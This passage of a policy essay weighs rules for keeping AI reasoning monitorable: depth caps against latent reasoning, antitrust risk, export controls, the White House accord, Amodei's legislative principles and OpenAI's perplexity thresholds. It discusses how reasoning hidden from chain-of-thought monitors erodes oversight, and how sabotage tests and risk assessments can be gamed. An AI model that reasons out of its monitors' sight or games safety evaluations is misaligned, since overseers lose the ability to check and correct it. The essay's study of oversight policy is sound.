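Competing developers that agree not to use a more efficient design risk breaking competition law, even if they do it for safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the association's defence that price competition would lead to dangerous work. A court might be more lenient about an agreement on model architecture because it doesn't concern prices, but company lawyers would still have reason to worry.

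Each developer can avoid most of the problem by publishing its own policy without promising anything to the others. An independent body could collect depth figures and publish them as multiples of a public model's depth, so that competitors would not need to exchange technical details. Developers can also ask lawmakers for a common rule. A law is the safest route, and it also binds companies that would not volunteer.

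For open-weight models, which anyone can download, an architecture rule is much easier to apply than an outcome rule. Their designs are public, so Sheffield and colleagues could examine the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. An outcome rule assumes that a monitor is in use, but someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. They could also try to turn the model into a latent reasoner. Looping finished models has achieved little so far, but a well-funded group could achieve more with further training.

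Governments face a version of the same dilemma when developers are in different countries. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants US rules combined with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. The Business Times reports that he supports three bills on export restrictions, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. If these measures keep foreign competitors behind, US developers can more easily accept a monitorability tax.

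Export controls could also backfire by making latent reasoning more attractive to Chinese companies, since a developer that is short of chips has the most to gain from a design that needs less computing. *Policy Options* describes an agreement between the United States and China as difficult but possible, if both conclude that readable reasoning is in their interest. The two countries have set up a hotline for AI incidents, but an agreement on architecture would also need a way to check designs that neither side wants to show the other.

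### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman says the companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

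An external auditor could easily confirm a depth figure as part of a wider review. But a voluntary accord doesn't add the penalty that the payoff table shows is needed, so a company that found latent reasoning very profitable would mainly risk its reputation by breaking the accord.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei went further on 30 November and proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to Diario TI, frontier companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though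 Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds.

Checking the architecture before training would suit a writing rule. If an inspector could do this and block the run, the company wouldn't yet have a finished model to defend. The law would also apply to all the leading US companies at once, so obeying it would put each of them at much less of a competitive disadvantage.

Mowshowitz suspects that companies could easily manipulate the risk assessments. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law, SB 53, and kept another as its real policy. A depth figure is harder to manipulate than a long written assessment, because an inspector can repeat the calculation. The sabotage test would be easier to manipulate than the depth figure, because its result depends heavily on elicitation.

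Amodei proposes that a company wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. Inspectors could use that time to run the long agent tests that UK AISI couldn't complete for Astra. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

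### OpenAI's limits on capability

Altman and Brockman published their essay on the same day. OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. It says the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman also said that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the immediate term.

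OpenAI also says that shared standards must "accommodate different technical approaches". An outcome rule fits that requirement much better than an architecture rule, because a company with a latent reasoner and a good enough decoder could presumably meet the outcome rule.

The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for all developers.

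The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports perplexity figures of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematics problems. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures are natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%, and a figure of 0.70 corresponds to about 50%.

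Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone, also reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI seems to be preparing for a time when written reasoning is no longer enough to monitor AI, while a rule requiring written reasoning is meant to keep it useful for monitoring.

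A perplexity limit would still help the writing rule indirectly. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. Limiting perplexity would therefore slow the growth of this unwritten ability, which a depth cap barely affects. But draganover adds that architectural changes such as looping can increase it further. A developer could comply with a perplexity limit and still add loops, so the limit should be paired with a depth cap.

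Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its scores on its own unpublished code, which competitors can't use, and scores also vary with how a model divides text into tokens. An independent body could test every model on the same secret text and calculate the score per character instead of per token. Reports on Pachocki's post named no other developer that had agreed to his limits. draganover says Anthropic has also published perplexity scores, and wants every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to its models' no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

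### What a pledge would have to say

The Forum's norm, Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's proposed standards all allow developers to build latent reasoners under some conditions. OpenAI's commitment not to grade the chain of thought of its most advanced models concerns training, so it doesn't rule out reasoning in vectors either. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's covers only that model.

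OpenAI could turn that statement into a pledge by naming a public model, promising that no near-frontier system it builds will exceed a stated multiple of that model's depth, and letting an outsider check that it complies. The pledge would have to cover internal prototypes and the models that write its training text. If Pachocki's figure is right, the pledge would require OpenAI to change almost nothing today, and a competitor that refused to match it would have to explain why.
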